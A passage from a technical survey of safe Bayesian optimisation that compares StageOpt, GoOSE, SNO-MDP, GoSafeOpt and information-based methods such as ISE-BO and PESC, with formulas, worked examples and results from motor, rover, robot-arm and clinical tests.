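The borrowed data replace some of the trials the learner would otherwise need for safety exploration. In one run they produced three separate safe regions, and the learner explored all of them, which it might never have done from a single seed. But a setting in a distant region can be trusted only to the extent that the two antennas are alike. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation before the learner borrows any data, but they leave this to future work.

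## Expanding the safe set first, or only where the objective calls for it

SafeOpt chooses its trials by comparing interval widths, so its choice can depend on the units of measurement, and it expands the safe set even towards poor options. StageOpt and GoOSE both drop the comparison. StageOpt finishes expanding the safe set before it optimises. GoOSE optimises from the start and expands the set only when the optimiser proposes an option that the learner cannot yet certify as safe.

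### StageOpt: certify first, optimise afterwards

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, keep SafeOpt's safe set $S_t$ and its expanders $G_t$ but have no list of maximisers. In the first stage the learner ignores the objective and tries the expander whose safety is least certain:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t} \ \max_{i} \big(u_t^{s_i}(x) - l_t^{s_i}(x)\big),$$

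where $i$ runs over the constraints only. In the second stage it runs GP-UCB inside the safe set, so it tries the certified option with the highest upper bound on $f$.

The learner switches to the second stage when every expander's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$ for every constraint. A user can also cap the first stage at a fixed number of trials. Readings from the second stage may still enlarge the safe set, but Sui and colleagues consider this unlikely.

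The first rule uses only $s$ and the second ranks options only by $f$, so changing the units of $f$ no longer changes which option the learner tries. The first rule still compares constraints with one another, so a user with a temperature limit and a force limit has to put them on a common scale. The two stages can also use different kinds of measurement. In a clinic, the first stage needs only the patient's report of whether a stimulation is comfortable. The second stage can use any standard optimiser, including one that learns from a patient's preferences between stimulations instead of from scores.

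The analysis is simple too, because each stage has its own bound. For the first stage, Sui and colleagues obtain the same formula for $t^*$ as SafeOpt has, with a modern $\beta$, and it now bounds the number of trials needed to certify the whole reachable region to within $\varepsilon$. For the second, they show that $Y$ trials suffice to find an option within $\zeta$ of the best one in that region. Their condition on $Y$ simplifies to

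$$\frac{Y}{\beta_Y^2\,\gamma_Y} \ge \frac{32}{\zeta^2}.$$

The number of reachable options appears only in the first bound. With 200 reachable options, a noise variance of 0.0025, and the same accuracy and constants in both stages, the first bound is more than eight times the second. Both are worst-case figures, and $t^*$ can be loose, as the previous section showed, but they suggest that most of the evaluations needed for the guarantee go to expansion.

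Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid of options. They drew 30 combinations of objective and constraints, started from 10 safe seeds for each, and ran 100 trials per seed. They tested three settings: one with a single constraint, one with three constraints of different length scales, and one with preferences instead of scores. An option was safe only if the constraint was at least half a standard deviation above its mean, which rules out roughly two thirds of the grid. StageOpt switched from expanding the safe set to optimizing once the set had stopped growing for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. It expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good options sooner, though the two performed about equally in the simplest setting.

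Two features of the test help StageOpt. The constraints varied only a tenth as much as the objective, and without rescaling, such a difference leads SafeOpt to neglect the constraints because it compares widths. The score was also the best value found so far, so poor options tried during the first stage used up trials but did not lower the score.

They then used the preference version to choose electrode patterns for a patient with tetraplegia who was relearning to grip. Over ten weeks, the patient went through 564 trials with an array of 32 electrodes, and the algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region between the 300th and 400th trials, and after about 400 trials its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. The experiment involved only one patient and did not compare the algorithm with any other.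 The method also assumes that the patient's response does not change, so any recovery over the ten weeks would make the later patterns look better than they are. Still, the timing shows that fully expanding the safe set can take more than half of all the trials.

Other methods also start with a separate phase. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) has a cruder one, in which the learner draws options at random from a set already known to be safe. The user fixes the number of draws in advance, aiming for the resulting safe set to contain the best option with high probability, and the algorithm then runs GP-UCB. Later sections cover two more methods with separate phases, Safe-LUCB for linear problems and ActSafe for reinforcement learning.

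### A cheaper first stage, tried on a motor

The search for expanders is slow when the learner relies on the GP alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, skip this step. Their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, has the same two stages as StageOpt, but in the first it simply looks at the edge of the safe set:

$$\mathcal{B}_n = \{x \in S_n : \min_i\, l_n^{s_i}(x) \le \tau_n\}.$$

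These are the safe options whose lower bound is above the limit by at most a small tolerance $\tau_n$. The learner tries the one with the largest standard deviation for any constraint. In the four-option example, the lower bounds on $s$ are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the learner picks C, the same option it would pick with the full search for expanders.

The shortcut is exact only if uncertainty about $s$ grows steadily from the options already tried towards the edge. Wang and colleagues show that this holds after a single noiseless reading with a squared exponential kernel, but say it can fail after several. They therefore treat the rule as a heuristic. In their tests on three standard functions with 2, 6 and 10 dimensions, replacing the expanders with the edge did not make the results worse.

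The algorithm's other new element is an additive kernel, which models each function as a sum of simpler functions that each depend on only some of the parameters. The learner can then use each reading to infer something about every setting that shares those parameter values, which helps when a few dozen trials can't cover all the dimensions.

Their main experiment tuned a permanent magnet synchronous motor. Its controller has six gains that affect one another, two for speed and four for current. The score rewarded fast settling and penalised overshoot and steady-state error, the gap that remains between the actual and desired speed. Limits applied to the score itself, the steady-state error and the energy of the control signal. They ran each method five times, with 100 trials per run. SwarmSafeOpt and SwarmStageOpt are versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt for larger parameter spaces.

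| Method | Best score | Overshoot (rad/s) | Threshold violations in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial controller | 11.68 | 11.79 | – |
| SwarmSafeOpt | 21.43 | 3.32 | 39 |
| SwarmStageOpt | 23.71 | 6.06 | 61 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.79 | 0.96 | 39 |

SafeCtrlBO found the best controller, and the edge rule cut the time per trial from about 48 to about 28 seconds. The rule probably contributed little to the higher score, since without the additive kernel it only matched the older methods on standard test functions.

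Nearly 8 per cent of SafeCtrlBO's trials broke a threshold, a high rate for a method meant to keep every trial safe. Wang and colleagues report that most of these trials missed the score threshold and fewer missed the one for steady-state error, so the motor ran badly but was not endangered. They also report that no trial broke the energy limit, which protects the hardware, and that most violations came from the first stage. A learner that deliberately works along the edge of the safe set has the least margin for small errors in its bounds.

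Their theory also shows how far such a run is from certifying everything. In it, the number of trials sufficient for a full expansion is a product with one factor per parameter. Even for the simplest additive kernel, that product is a million trials when there are six gains, the region is as wide as the length scale in each direction, each gain's part of the kernel has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the target for the final standard deviation is 0.25. Fewer may be enough, but nobody tuning a motor will run more than a tiny fraction of that number, so in practice a first stage ends when its budget runs out.

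### GoOSE: expanding towards a target

Turchetta and colleagues object to treating a large safe set as a goal in itself. In one of their examples, StageOpt keeps testing options near the safety limit although the best option is already known to be safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes the same complaint about SafeOpt, whose expansion it calls "undirected". As a remedy, Turchetta and colleagues propose GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on for any optimiser that does not account for safety.

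GoOSE keeps two sets, both built up from the seed. The pessimistic safe set contains the options that the learner may try, and comes from repeating SafeOpt's Lipschitz test until it adds nothing. The optimistic safe set comes from repeating a more generous test, which uses the upper bound on $s$ and allows for an error of $\varepsilon$. Given a set $S$ of options, one step of it yields

$$o_t(S) = \{x : u_t^s(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \varepsilon \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } z \in S\}.$$

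The optimistic set therefore contains every option that the learner might still certify if $s$ is as high as it plausibly could be. The repetition takes computation but no trials. If each option in a chain has a lower bound high enough to certify the next, GoOSE certifies the whole chain at once, whereas an older method by Turchetta and others needs a trial for each link.

A round then goes as follows.

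1. The optimiser proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the optimiser is GP-UCB, the target is the option with the highest upper bound on $f$.
2. If the target is in the pessimistic set, the learner tries it and passes the reading of $f$ to the optimiser.
3. If not, the learner tries a safe option that may help to certify the target, reads $s$, and recomputes both sets. It repeats this until the target either enters the pessimistic set, in which case the learner tries it, or drops out of the optimistic set, in which case the optimiser has to propose another.

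A target that drops out may still be safe. The learner has found only that it could not certify the target as safe from this seed, even if it knew $s$ to within $\varepsilon$ at every option it can reach.

In the third step, the learner must choose an expander even though the target may be too far away for any safe option to certify directly. It first excludes the safe options where it already knows $s$ to within $\varepsilon$. It then ranks the uncertified options in the optimistic set by a user-defined priority, such as how short the path to the target is. Going down the ranking, it stops at the first option $z$ that some remaining safe option $x$ could certify in a single step, which requires $u_t^s(x) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0$. Of the safe options that could certify $z$, it tries the one with the widest interval. The learner thus works towards a distant target by certifying options along the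 way. If all priorities are equal, GoOSE expands the safe set everywhere, as the older methods do.

For any choice of priorities, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and the number of trials spent on safety never exceeds a limit much like SafeOpt's $t^*$. The worst case is therefore no better than for full expansion, but GoOSE reaches it only if the optimiser keeps proposing targets that require it. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that the optimiser ends up trying the same options it would have chosen if given a suitable safe set at the start. GP-UCB therefore keeps its bound on cumulative regret, apart from the trials spent on safety. StageOpt has no comparable bound for its first stage.

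In the original table of the four-option example, D has the highest upper bound on $f$, 2.1. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, D is in the optimistic set, because C's upper bound on $s$ is 1.7 and $1.7 - 1 - 0.1$ is positive. GP-UCB therefore proposes D, and GoOSE measures C. StageOpt also measures C, which is its only expander. If the learner certifies options through the GP with a correlation of 0.9 between C and D, both methods need about 20 trials of C before they try D. Those trials earn about 4 in total, whereas 20 trials of A would have earned 20.

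If $s$ at C is really 0.9, neither GoOSE nor StageOpt can certify D under the Lipschitz test. GoOSE stops trying after 24 trials, when C's upper bound falls below 1.1. StageOpt goes on for 99 trials, until the bound falls below 1.0, because its test for expanders does not subtract $\varepsilon$.

Now suppose that $f$ at D has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its upper bound is 0.7, below A's lower bound of 0.8, so D cannot be the best option whether or not it is safe. GP-UCB proposes B, which is already certified, and later divides its trials between A and B, so GoOSE never measures C. StageOpt still uses its 20 trials on C, earning about 16 less reward than it would have from A, and then does not sample D.

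GoOSE does not compare a target's value with the number of trials needed to certify it as safe. In the original table, D has about a 43 per cent chance of beating A, and the learner uses 20 trials to find out whether it may try D. If noisier readings raised that number to 200, the learner would still run them all.

### Is full expansion wasteful?

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, using GP-UCB, with SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions drawn from a GP. They used 40 functions on a line of 200 options and 10 on a grid of 25 by 25, with $\beta = 3$. They scored each method by its average regret over all trials, including those used to explore for safety. GoOSE's regret fell faster than that of the other two methods in both cases, and the gap was larger on the grid. They explain that a two-dimensional safe set has a longer edge, most of which is irrelevant to the optimum.

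This seems to contradict the good results for StageOpt because the two papers used different scores and different kinds of test functions. Sui and colleagues scored the best option found so far, so a first stage that quickly maps the safe region does little harm. Turchetta and colleagues penalized the learner for every poor trial. They also used one function as both objective and constraint, so options at the edge of the safe set were always poor, and a method that samples the edge was bound to score badly. In StageOpt's tests the objective and constraint were unrelated, so an option at the edge could be excellent.

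A learner that follows only an expansion rule does linger at the edge of the safe set, as Bottero and colleagues describe. It samples close to the border until the set can grow no further, continues there until its uncertainty along the border is very low, and only then turns to the interior. StageOpt's switching condition has the same effect when $\varepsilon$ is small, which is presumably why its designers replaced it in their tests with a check on whether the set was still growing.

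How much GoOSE saves depends on whether the learner can tell in advance that a region is poor. Far from any readings, a GP's predictions revert to its prior. With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 3$, the upper bound there is 3, so GP-UCB selects an unexplored option over a known one worth 2. If many such options remain in the optimistic set, GoOSE expands toward them and may end up expanding the safe set about as much as StageOpt. GoOSE's advantage is largest when $f$ varies smoothly enough for readings inside the safe set to rule out options beyond it, or when the user knows the goal beforehand.

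The tests with a known goal are the most favourable to GoOSE. In these tests, the options are places on a map, and the learner moves from one to the next. A place counts as safe only if the learner can also reach it and return from it by a safe path. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on 16 maps of Mars, each 100 to 150 tiles wide, with four pairs of start and goal on each map. The rover did not know the slopes in advance and had to avoid any steeper than 25 degrees. The table shows each method's results as a percentage of SafeMDP's. SafeMDP is an older method that applies SafeOpt's undirected expansion to maps. SafeExpOpt-MDP, from 2018, takes the goal into account but is not guaranteed to find a path.

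| Method | Samples to first path | Cost of exploration | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed less than a third as many samples as undirected expansion. On 800 artificial maps the reduction was similar, a factor of about 2.5. SafeExpOpt-MDP needed somewhat more samples than GoOSE but had a far lower exploration cost, which it is designed to minimise. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also lower this cost if its priorities depended on the rover's current position. Since the goal was fixed, the test shows the value of directed expansion but not how well an optimiser chooses targets.

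*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) offers both kinds of expansion for machines with complicated dynamics. In the goal-directed version, the learner picks the location that looks best in the optimistic set and, if it cannot safely go there yet, heads for the closest safe location to it. It stops once it has achieved the objective, even if much of the safe region remains unexplored. The full version may have an advantage if the user later changes the objective, though none of these tests measure this. Its complete map of what is safe would still be useful, whereas GoOSE would have to start expanding again in new directions.

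### Stopping the first stage early

A learner can also keep separate stages but end the first once further expansion cannot increase the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) does this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of problems like the rover's, where a learner moves between states and collects a reward in each. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, expands the safe set in the first stage as StageOpt does, then plans routes through the certified states in the second, using the upper confidence bound on each state's reward.

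The stopping test, called ES², imagines a world that is as favourable to expansion as the data allow. In this world the learner may enter every state in the optimistic safe set. States that are not yet certified pay their upper bound on reward, and certified ones pay only their lower bound:

$$r'(x) = \begin{cases} \mu^r(x) + \beta\sigma^r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is not yet certified,}\\ \mu^r(x) - \beta\sigma^r(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is certified.}\end{cases}$$

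The learner computes the best plan for the imagined world. If that plan stays inside the certified region, no uncertified state can be worth visiting, so the first stage ends. Wachi and Sui prove that the final plan is still close to the best safe one.

For single trials, the test compares the best upper bound outside the safe set with the best lower bound inside it. In the original four-option table, these are 2.1 for D and 0.8 for A, so expansion continues. If D's upper bound is lowered to 0.7, expansion stops immediately and SNO-MDP, like GoOSE, does not try C. The two methods differ when expansion continues, because SNO-MDP then tries the most uncertain expander anywhere rather than the one that leads to the promising state.

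ES² assumes that every state in the optimistic set will prove safe, which is often unrealistic. A practical variant, P-ES², multiplies the value of entering a state by the probability that it is safe. D has about a 0.84 probability of being safe. If its upper bound on $f$ were 0.9, ES² would continue, since 0.9 exceeds 0.8, but P-ES² would stop, since 0.84 times 0.9 is about 0.76. P-ES² stops sooner but loses the proof of near-optimality. Neither version affects safety, because they only determine when to stop expanding.

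Wachi and Sui tested the methods on a Martian map of 40 by 30 tiles, with an invented smooth reward and the same 25-degree limit. The table gives each method's total reward over an episode as a fraction of the total for a planner that knew the reward and the slopes from the start. No method took an unsafe action.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
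| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Comparing the first and fourth rows gives the clearest measurement of how much reward is lost to full expansion, because they differ only in when the first stage ends. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP collected less reward than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which does not guarantee a near-optimal plan. The figures come from one map and one reward function, and a longer episode would leave more time to make up the reward lost in the first stage.

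### Reaching a separate safe region

StageOpt, GoOSE and SNO-MDP all grow the safe set outwards from the seed, so none of them can cross a wide unsafe stretch to reach a better region beyond it. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) can reach such a region if the learner can interrupt its trials. Each trial tests one setting of a robot's controller during a movement that lasts some time. If the movement starts to go wrong, the robot can switch to another controller before it hits anything.

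The algorithm alternates between a local and a global stage. The local stage is SafeOpt, except that the learner also stores every state the robot passes through, together with the controller in use. A controller that completed a movement safely can also finish it safely from any state along the way, so it can serve as a backup for those states. The global stage begins once the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders is below $\varepsilon$ and the safe set has stopped growing.

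In the global stage the learner runs the controller outside the safe set whose safety is most uncertain. At every reading of the robot's state $x$, it looks for a stored pair of a backup controller $a_s$ and a state $x_s$ such that

$$l^s(a_s) \ge L_x\big(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\big).$$

Here $L_x$ limits how fast the safety margin can change from one state to another, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the robot can move before the next reading. If the backup's lower bound is 0.5, $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.05$, the backup covers any state within 0.2 of the stored one. If no stored pair satisfies the condition, the robot switches to the backup with the largest margin, and the learner marks the new controller as failed. If the movement finishes without a switch, the new controller is safe and becomes the seed for another local stage. Later local stages add backups, so the learner rechecks failed controllers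 and may try them again.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that all trials are safe with high probability, and that the learner finds a controller close to the best safe one overall if its global trials land in the right region. The proof requires the robot's future to depend only on its current state and the controller, and safety to depend on the worst moment of a movement, such as the closest approach to a wall. A limit on total energy would not qualify, because switching to a backup cannot recover energy the robot has already used. The method also does not help if a trial does its harm all at once.

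They tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, in 20 runs of 200 trials each. In the first task, the arm had to reach a given position, and the learner tuned two parameters. A grid search had found two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region of its seed, where it could barely improve on the initial controller. GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value in the grid search. On average, 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt. The failures happened in the local stage, although the global stage was supposed to be riskier. In a second task, with four parameters, GoSafeOpt again found better controllers than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger parameter spaces, and neither had any failures.

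The global stage has the same timing problem as StageOpt, since waiting for the local stage to finish can use up most of the trials. Sukhija and colleagues therefore suggest switching after a fixed number of local trials, and shortening the local stage each time a global search finds nothing. Their method chooses which distant controller to run without considering the objective, so the learner may use global trials on regions that GoOSE's optimiser would never propose.

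## Scoring a trial by what it reveals about safety and about the optimum

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE use the width of a confidence interval to choose which safe option to measure. A wide interval does not mean that a trial there would show whether any other option is safe, and widths for $f$ and $s$ are in different units. Information-based methods instead estimate how much a trial would reveal about a given question. They measure this in the same unit for every question, so they can compare a trial that helps with safety to one that helps with the optimum.

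### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a learner is about some quantity $T$. If $T$ can take several values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its entropy is

$$H[T] = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads 84 per cent of the time has 0.44 nats, and one that always lands heads has zero. For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so halving the standard deviation always removes 0.69 nats.

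The information gain from a reading $y$ is the expected fall in entropy:

$$I(T; y) = H[T] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[T \mid y]\big].$$

The learner does not know the reading in advance, so it averages over the readings its GP predicts. A surprising reading can leave the learner less certain than before, but readings never do so on average. The quantity is also symmetric, so $y$ reveals as much about $T$ as $T$ would reveal about $y$. Several methods use this symmetry because one direction is often much easier to calculate.

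The maximum information gain $\gamma$ in the formula for $\beta$ is the same measure, with $T$ as the whole unknown function. A narrower $T$ makes the learner explore for a particular purpose.

### What a trial reveals about safety

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, take $T$ to be the answer to a yes-or-no question: is option $z$ safe? Their method, ISE, looks for the safe option $x$ whose measurement would reveal most about the answer for some $z$. Under the GP, the probability that $z$ is unsafe is $p = \Psi(-\mu(z)/\sigma(z))$, where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ refer to $s$. The entropy of the answer is

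$$H(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

It peaks at 0.69 when the estimate of $s$ lies exactly on the safety limit. It falls towards zero as the estimate moves away from the limit in either direction, or as the standard deviation shrinks.

To get the information gain, the learner has to average this entropy over all possible readings at $x$, and the average has no closed formula. Bottero and colleagues therefore replace the entropy with a close approximation,

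$$\hat H(z) = \ln 2\; \exp\!\left(-c_1 \frac{\mu(z)^2}{\sigma(z)^2}\right), \qquad c_1 = \frac{1}{\pi\ln 2} \approx 0.459.$$

For D in the four-option example, where the mean and standard deviation of $s$ are both 0.5, the exact entropy is 0.437 and the approximation gives 0.438.

A trial at $x$ changes the estimate at $z$ in two ways. It removes a fraction $r$ of the variance there, and the learner can calculate that fraction before the trial:

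$$r = \rho^2\,\frac{\sigma(x)^2}{\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma_\nu^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the current correlation between $s(x)$ and $s(z)$, and $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the noise variance. The trial also shifts the mean at $z$ by an unknown amount, which follows a normal distribution with variance $r\,\sigma(z)^2$. Averaging $\hat H$ over that shift is a standard Gaussian integral. In terms of $r$, the result of Bottero and colleagues is

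$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\hat H(z \mid y)\big] = \ln 2\,\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+c_2 r}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{c_1}{1+c_2 r}\,\frac{\mu(z)^2}{\sigma(z)^2}\right), \qquad c_2 = 2c_1 - 1 \approx -0.082.$$

If the trial says nothing about $z$, then $r = 0$ and the entropy stays where it was. If it determines $s(z)$ exactly, then $r = 1$ and the expected entropy is zero. The ISE score of a safe option $x$ is the largest gain over all possible $z$:

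$$\alpha^{\text{ISE}}(x) = \max_{z}\; \Big(\hat H(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[\hat H(z \mid y)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the noise variance in the example is 0.01 and the correlation between $s$ at C and at D is 0.8. A trial of C then removes 60 per cent of the variance at D and cuts the expected entropy there from 0.44 to 0.28, so C scores 0.16. The best $z$ is D, since the same trial would cut the expected entropy about C's own safety by only 0.05.

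ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a list of expanders. It also accounts for noise in the next reading, which the width of an interval does not. If readings at C had a noise variance of 1, C's score would drop to 0.02, although its interval would be as wide as before. The score also falls when repeating a trial would be less informative. After one reading at C that matches the estimate, a second would reveal little more about D and scores only 0.006, even though D's lower bound has risen only from −0.5 to −0.13 and D is still not certified.

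Because the score depends on $\mu(z)^2$, learning that an option is unsafe counts as much as learning that it is safe. If the mean of $s$ at D were −0.5 instead of 0.5, C would still score 0.16, but the chance that the trial certifies D would fall from about 37 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The score also does not depend on $f$, so C would score the same even if D were certain to be worse than A.

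### What a trial reveals about the optimum

For the objective, Bottero and colleagues use max-value entropy search (MES), which Wang and Jegelka introduced in 2017. Here $T$ is $f^*$, the highest value of $f$ among the safe options. MES uses the value of the optimum rather than its location because a single number is easier to handle than a distribution over many options.

The calculation uses the symmetry of information gain. Suppose someone told the learner that the optimum is worth $f^*$. It would then know that $f(x)$ cannot exceed $f^*$, which cuts off the upper tail of the normal distribution at $x$. The loss of entropy from this cut is large when the tail holds much of the distribution. With $\theta = (f^* - \mu(x))/\sigma(x)$, and with $\psi$ for the standard normal density, the score is

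$$\alpha^{\text{MES}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f^*}\!\left[\frac{\theta\,\psi(\theta)}{2\Psi(\theta)} - \ln \Psi(\theta)\right].$$

The learner does not know $f^*$, so it draws plausible values from its model and averages over them. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search* (Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original method's shortcut of treating the values at different options as independent produces values of $f^*$ that are far too extreme, and that the error grows with the number of options. Drawing the values jointly at 2,000 options took less than a second and gave much better results.

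Suppose one draw in the example gives an optimum of 1.3. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the estimate for B, which scores 0.22, and three above the estimate for A, which scores 0.008. It is 5.5 above the estimate for C, which scores practically nothing. A is the best option so far, but the learner has little reason to try it because its value is already well known. Like SafeOpt, MES explores for the task and leaves exploitation until the learning is over.

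### Taking the larger of the two scores

ISE-BO, the full algorithm of Bottero and colleagues, tries the safe option with the highest score of either kind:

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\ \max\big\{\alpha^{\text{ISE}}(x),\ \alpha^{\text{MES}}(x)\big\}.$$

ISE and MES can be combined because both measure a trial's value in the same unit, the information it is expected to provide. A learner using only ISE would keep sampling at the edge of the safe set, and one using only MES can get stuck inside it. With the combined rule, the learner expands the safe set when that is the most informative choice and otherwise searches for the optimum.

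In the example, the learner tries B because its score of 0.22 is higher than C's 0.16. If the reading matches the estimate and the sampled optimum is still 1.3, B's score falls to about 0.0001, and the learner tries C next. Measuring $f$ in units a tenth as large would change nothing here, provided the GP's prior and noise were rescaled too, because $\theta$ has no units, but the same change made SafeOpt delay trying C.

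The two scores are still not fully comparable. Bottero and colleagues caution that the trade-off works best when $f$ and $s$ share the same scale. Their theory models both functions with one kernel, so if the scales differ, a prior that suits $f$ may be much too wide or too narrow for $s$. ISE also measures information about a yes-or-no outcome, so it can never exceed 0.69 nats, whereas $f^*$ is continuous and a precise reading may reveal more about it.

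The MES formula also treats the reading of $f$ as free of noise, a simplification that Perrone and colleagues adopt in their main derivation. Suppose the learner draws a fresh optimum after the trial of B, and the draw lies half a standard deviation above A's estimate. The formula gives A a score of 0.50 however small that standard deviation has become, which is enough to beat C every time. But the true information from a noisy reading shrinks with the standard deviation. Bottero and colleagues give an upper bound of half the ratio of the variance of $f$ to the noise variance, which is below 0.05 after ten trials of A. An implementation should therefore include the noise.

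Their main theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm has the best reachable option in its safe set after $N_S N_\varepsilon$ trials and knows its value with a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon$ after $(N_S+1)N_\varepsilon$ trials. Here $N_S$ is the number of truly safe options, and $N_\varepsilon$ depends on the kernel, the noise and the target $\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes a finite set of options, although one of the method's attractions is that it works on continuous ones. It also replaces the MES score with

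$$\hat\alpha^{\text{MES}}(x) = \frac{\sigma(x)^2}{(\varphi - \mu(x))^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is a constant that must stay above every estimate of $f$ in the safe set throughout the run. With a single sampled optimum, this stand-in ranks the options exactly as MES does, but its size is different, and the size matters when the learner compares it with ISE. An option two standard deviations below the sampled optimum scores 0.08 under MES and 0.25 under the stand-in. The learner would prefer C, at 0.16, in the first case but not in the second.

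The number of trials in the bound is also far too large to be practical. The proof needs a small variance throughout the safe set, but an option well above the safety limit offers almost no information about safety, so ISE tends not to measure it. This makes the bound exponential. In the corresponding result for ISE alone, with estimates of $s$ up to 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\gamma$ held at 5, bringing every variance in a fixed safe set down to 0.04 takes up to about 20 million trials. The theorem shows that the learner does not stall forever. The 2022 paper had shown only that either the safe set kept growing or the learner's estimates of it became accurate. Neither result predicts how fast a real run will progress.

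### Should the learner add the scores instead?

A single trial usually returns readings of both $f$ and $s$, so it can reveal something about both safety and the optimum. Taking the maximum of the two scores ignores the smaller one. Suppose the example has a fifth option, E, which is certified safe and scores 0.13 for safety and 0.14 for the optimum. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between $s$ at either A or B and $s$ at either C or D.

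| Option | Safety (ISE) | Optimum (MES) | Larger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.216 | **0.216** | 0.223 |
| C | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| E | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.140 | **0.270** |

The learner tries B if it scores trials by the maximum, and E if it scores them by the sum. Which choice is right depends on whether the sum measures anything real.

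It does under certain conditions. Let $S$ be a fixed safe set, let $f^*_S$ be the best value of $f$ within it, and let $q_z$ be the answer to whether $z$ is safe. Suppose the model treats $f$ and $s$ as independent, and the noise in the two readings is independent as well. Then $y^f$ and $f^*_S$ have nothing to do with $y^s$ and $q_z$. The entropies of independent quantities add, both before and after the trial, and subtracting one from the other gives

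$$I\big((y^f, y^s);\,(f^*_S, q_z)\big) = I(y^f; f^*_S) + I(y^s; q_z).$$

The sum then equals the information the trial is expected to provide about the pair. In that case E is the more informative choice, and using the maximum gives it too low a score.

The loss is limited, however. A sum of two scores can't exceed twice the larger one, so the option with the largest single score always has at least half of the highest sum. The proof by Bottero and colleagues would also work with the sum in place of the maximum. It only requires a score that stays below a multiple of the variance at the chosen option and above some increasing function of the largest remaining variance, and the sum would meet both conditions with a larger constant.

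The equation no longer holds when the learner wants the best option among all that are truly safe, instead of the best within a fixed set. Suppose A is safe and worth 1. D is worth either 0 or 2 and is either safe or unsafe, with all four combinations equally likely. D is the best safe option only if it is both safe and worth 2, which has probability one quarter, so the entropy of the answer is 0.56 nats. An exact reading of $f$ at D gains 0.22 nats, and so does an exact reading of $s$. Both readings together gain the full 0.56, more than the 0.43 given by their sum, because each reading's relevance depends on the result of the other.

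The optimum depends on both $f$ and $s$, which the model treats as separate functions, so once the learner knows something about the optimum, a reading of $f$ can be informative about $s$. For example, if the learner finds out that D is not the optimum, and then that D is worth 2, it can conclude that D is unsafe.

### Choosing which function to measure

Some trials can measure safety or performance alone. For example, when engineers tune a neural network that must respond within a time limit, they can time an untrained network of the same size in seconds, but measuring its accuracy may take days of training. The learner then has to choose which of the two to measure as well as which option to try.

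*A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues, 2015) addresses this through predictive entropy search with constraints (PESC). Here $T$ is the location $x_*$ of the best option that satisfies every constraint. The learner calculates the score in three steps.

1. It draws complete versions of $f$ and the constraints from their GPs and finds the best permitted option in each draw. This produces $M$ plausible locations $x_*^1, \dots, x_*^M$.
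2. For each location, it works out how the predictions for $f$ and the constraints would change if that were the true answer. Near the supposed optimum, for instance, the constraints would have to be satisfied and $f$ would have to be good.
3. It compares the variance of each prediction before and after this change.

The score for measuring function $i$ at option $x$ is

$$\alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac12\ln\sigma_i^2(x) - \frac12\ln\sigma_i^2(x \mid x_*^j)\right),$$

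where the variances include the noise. For a trial that measures several functions together, the learner adds their scores.

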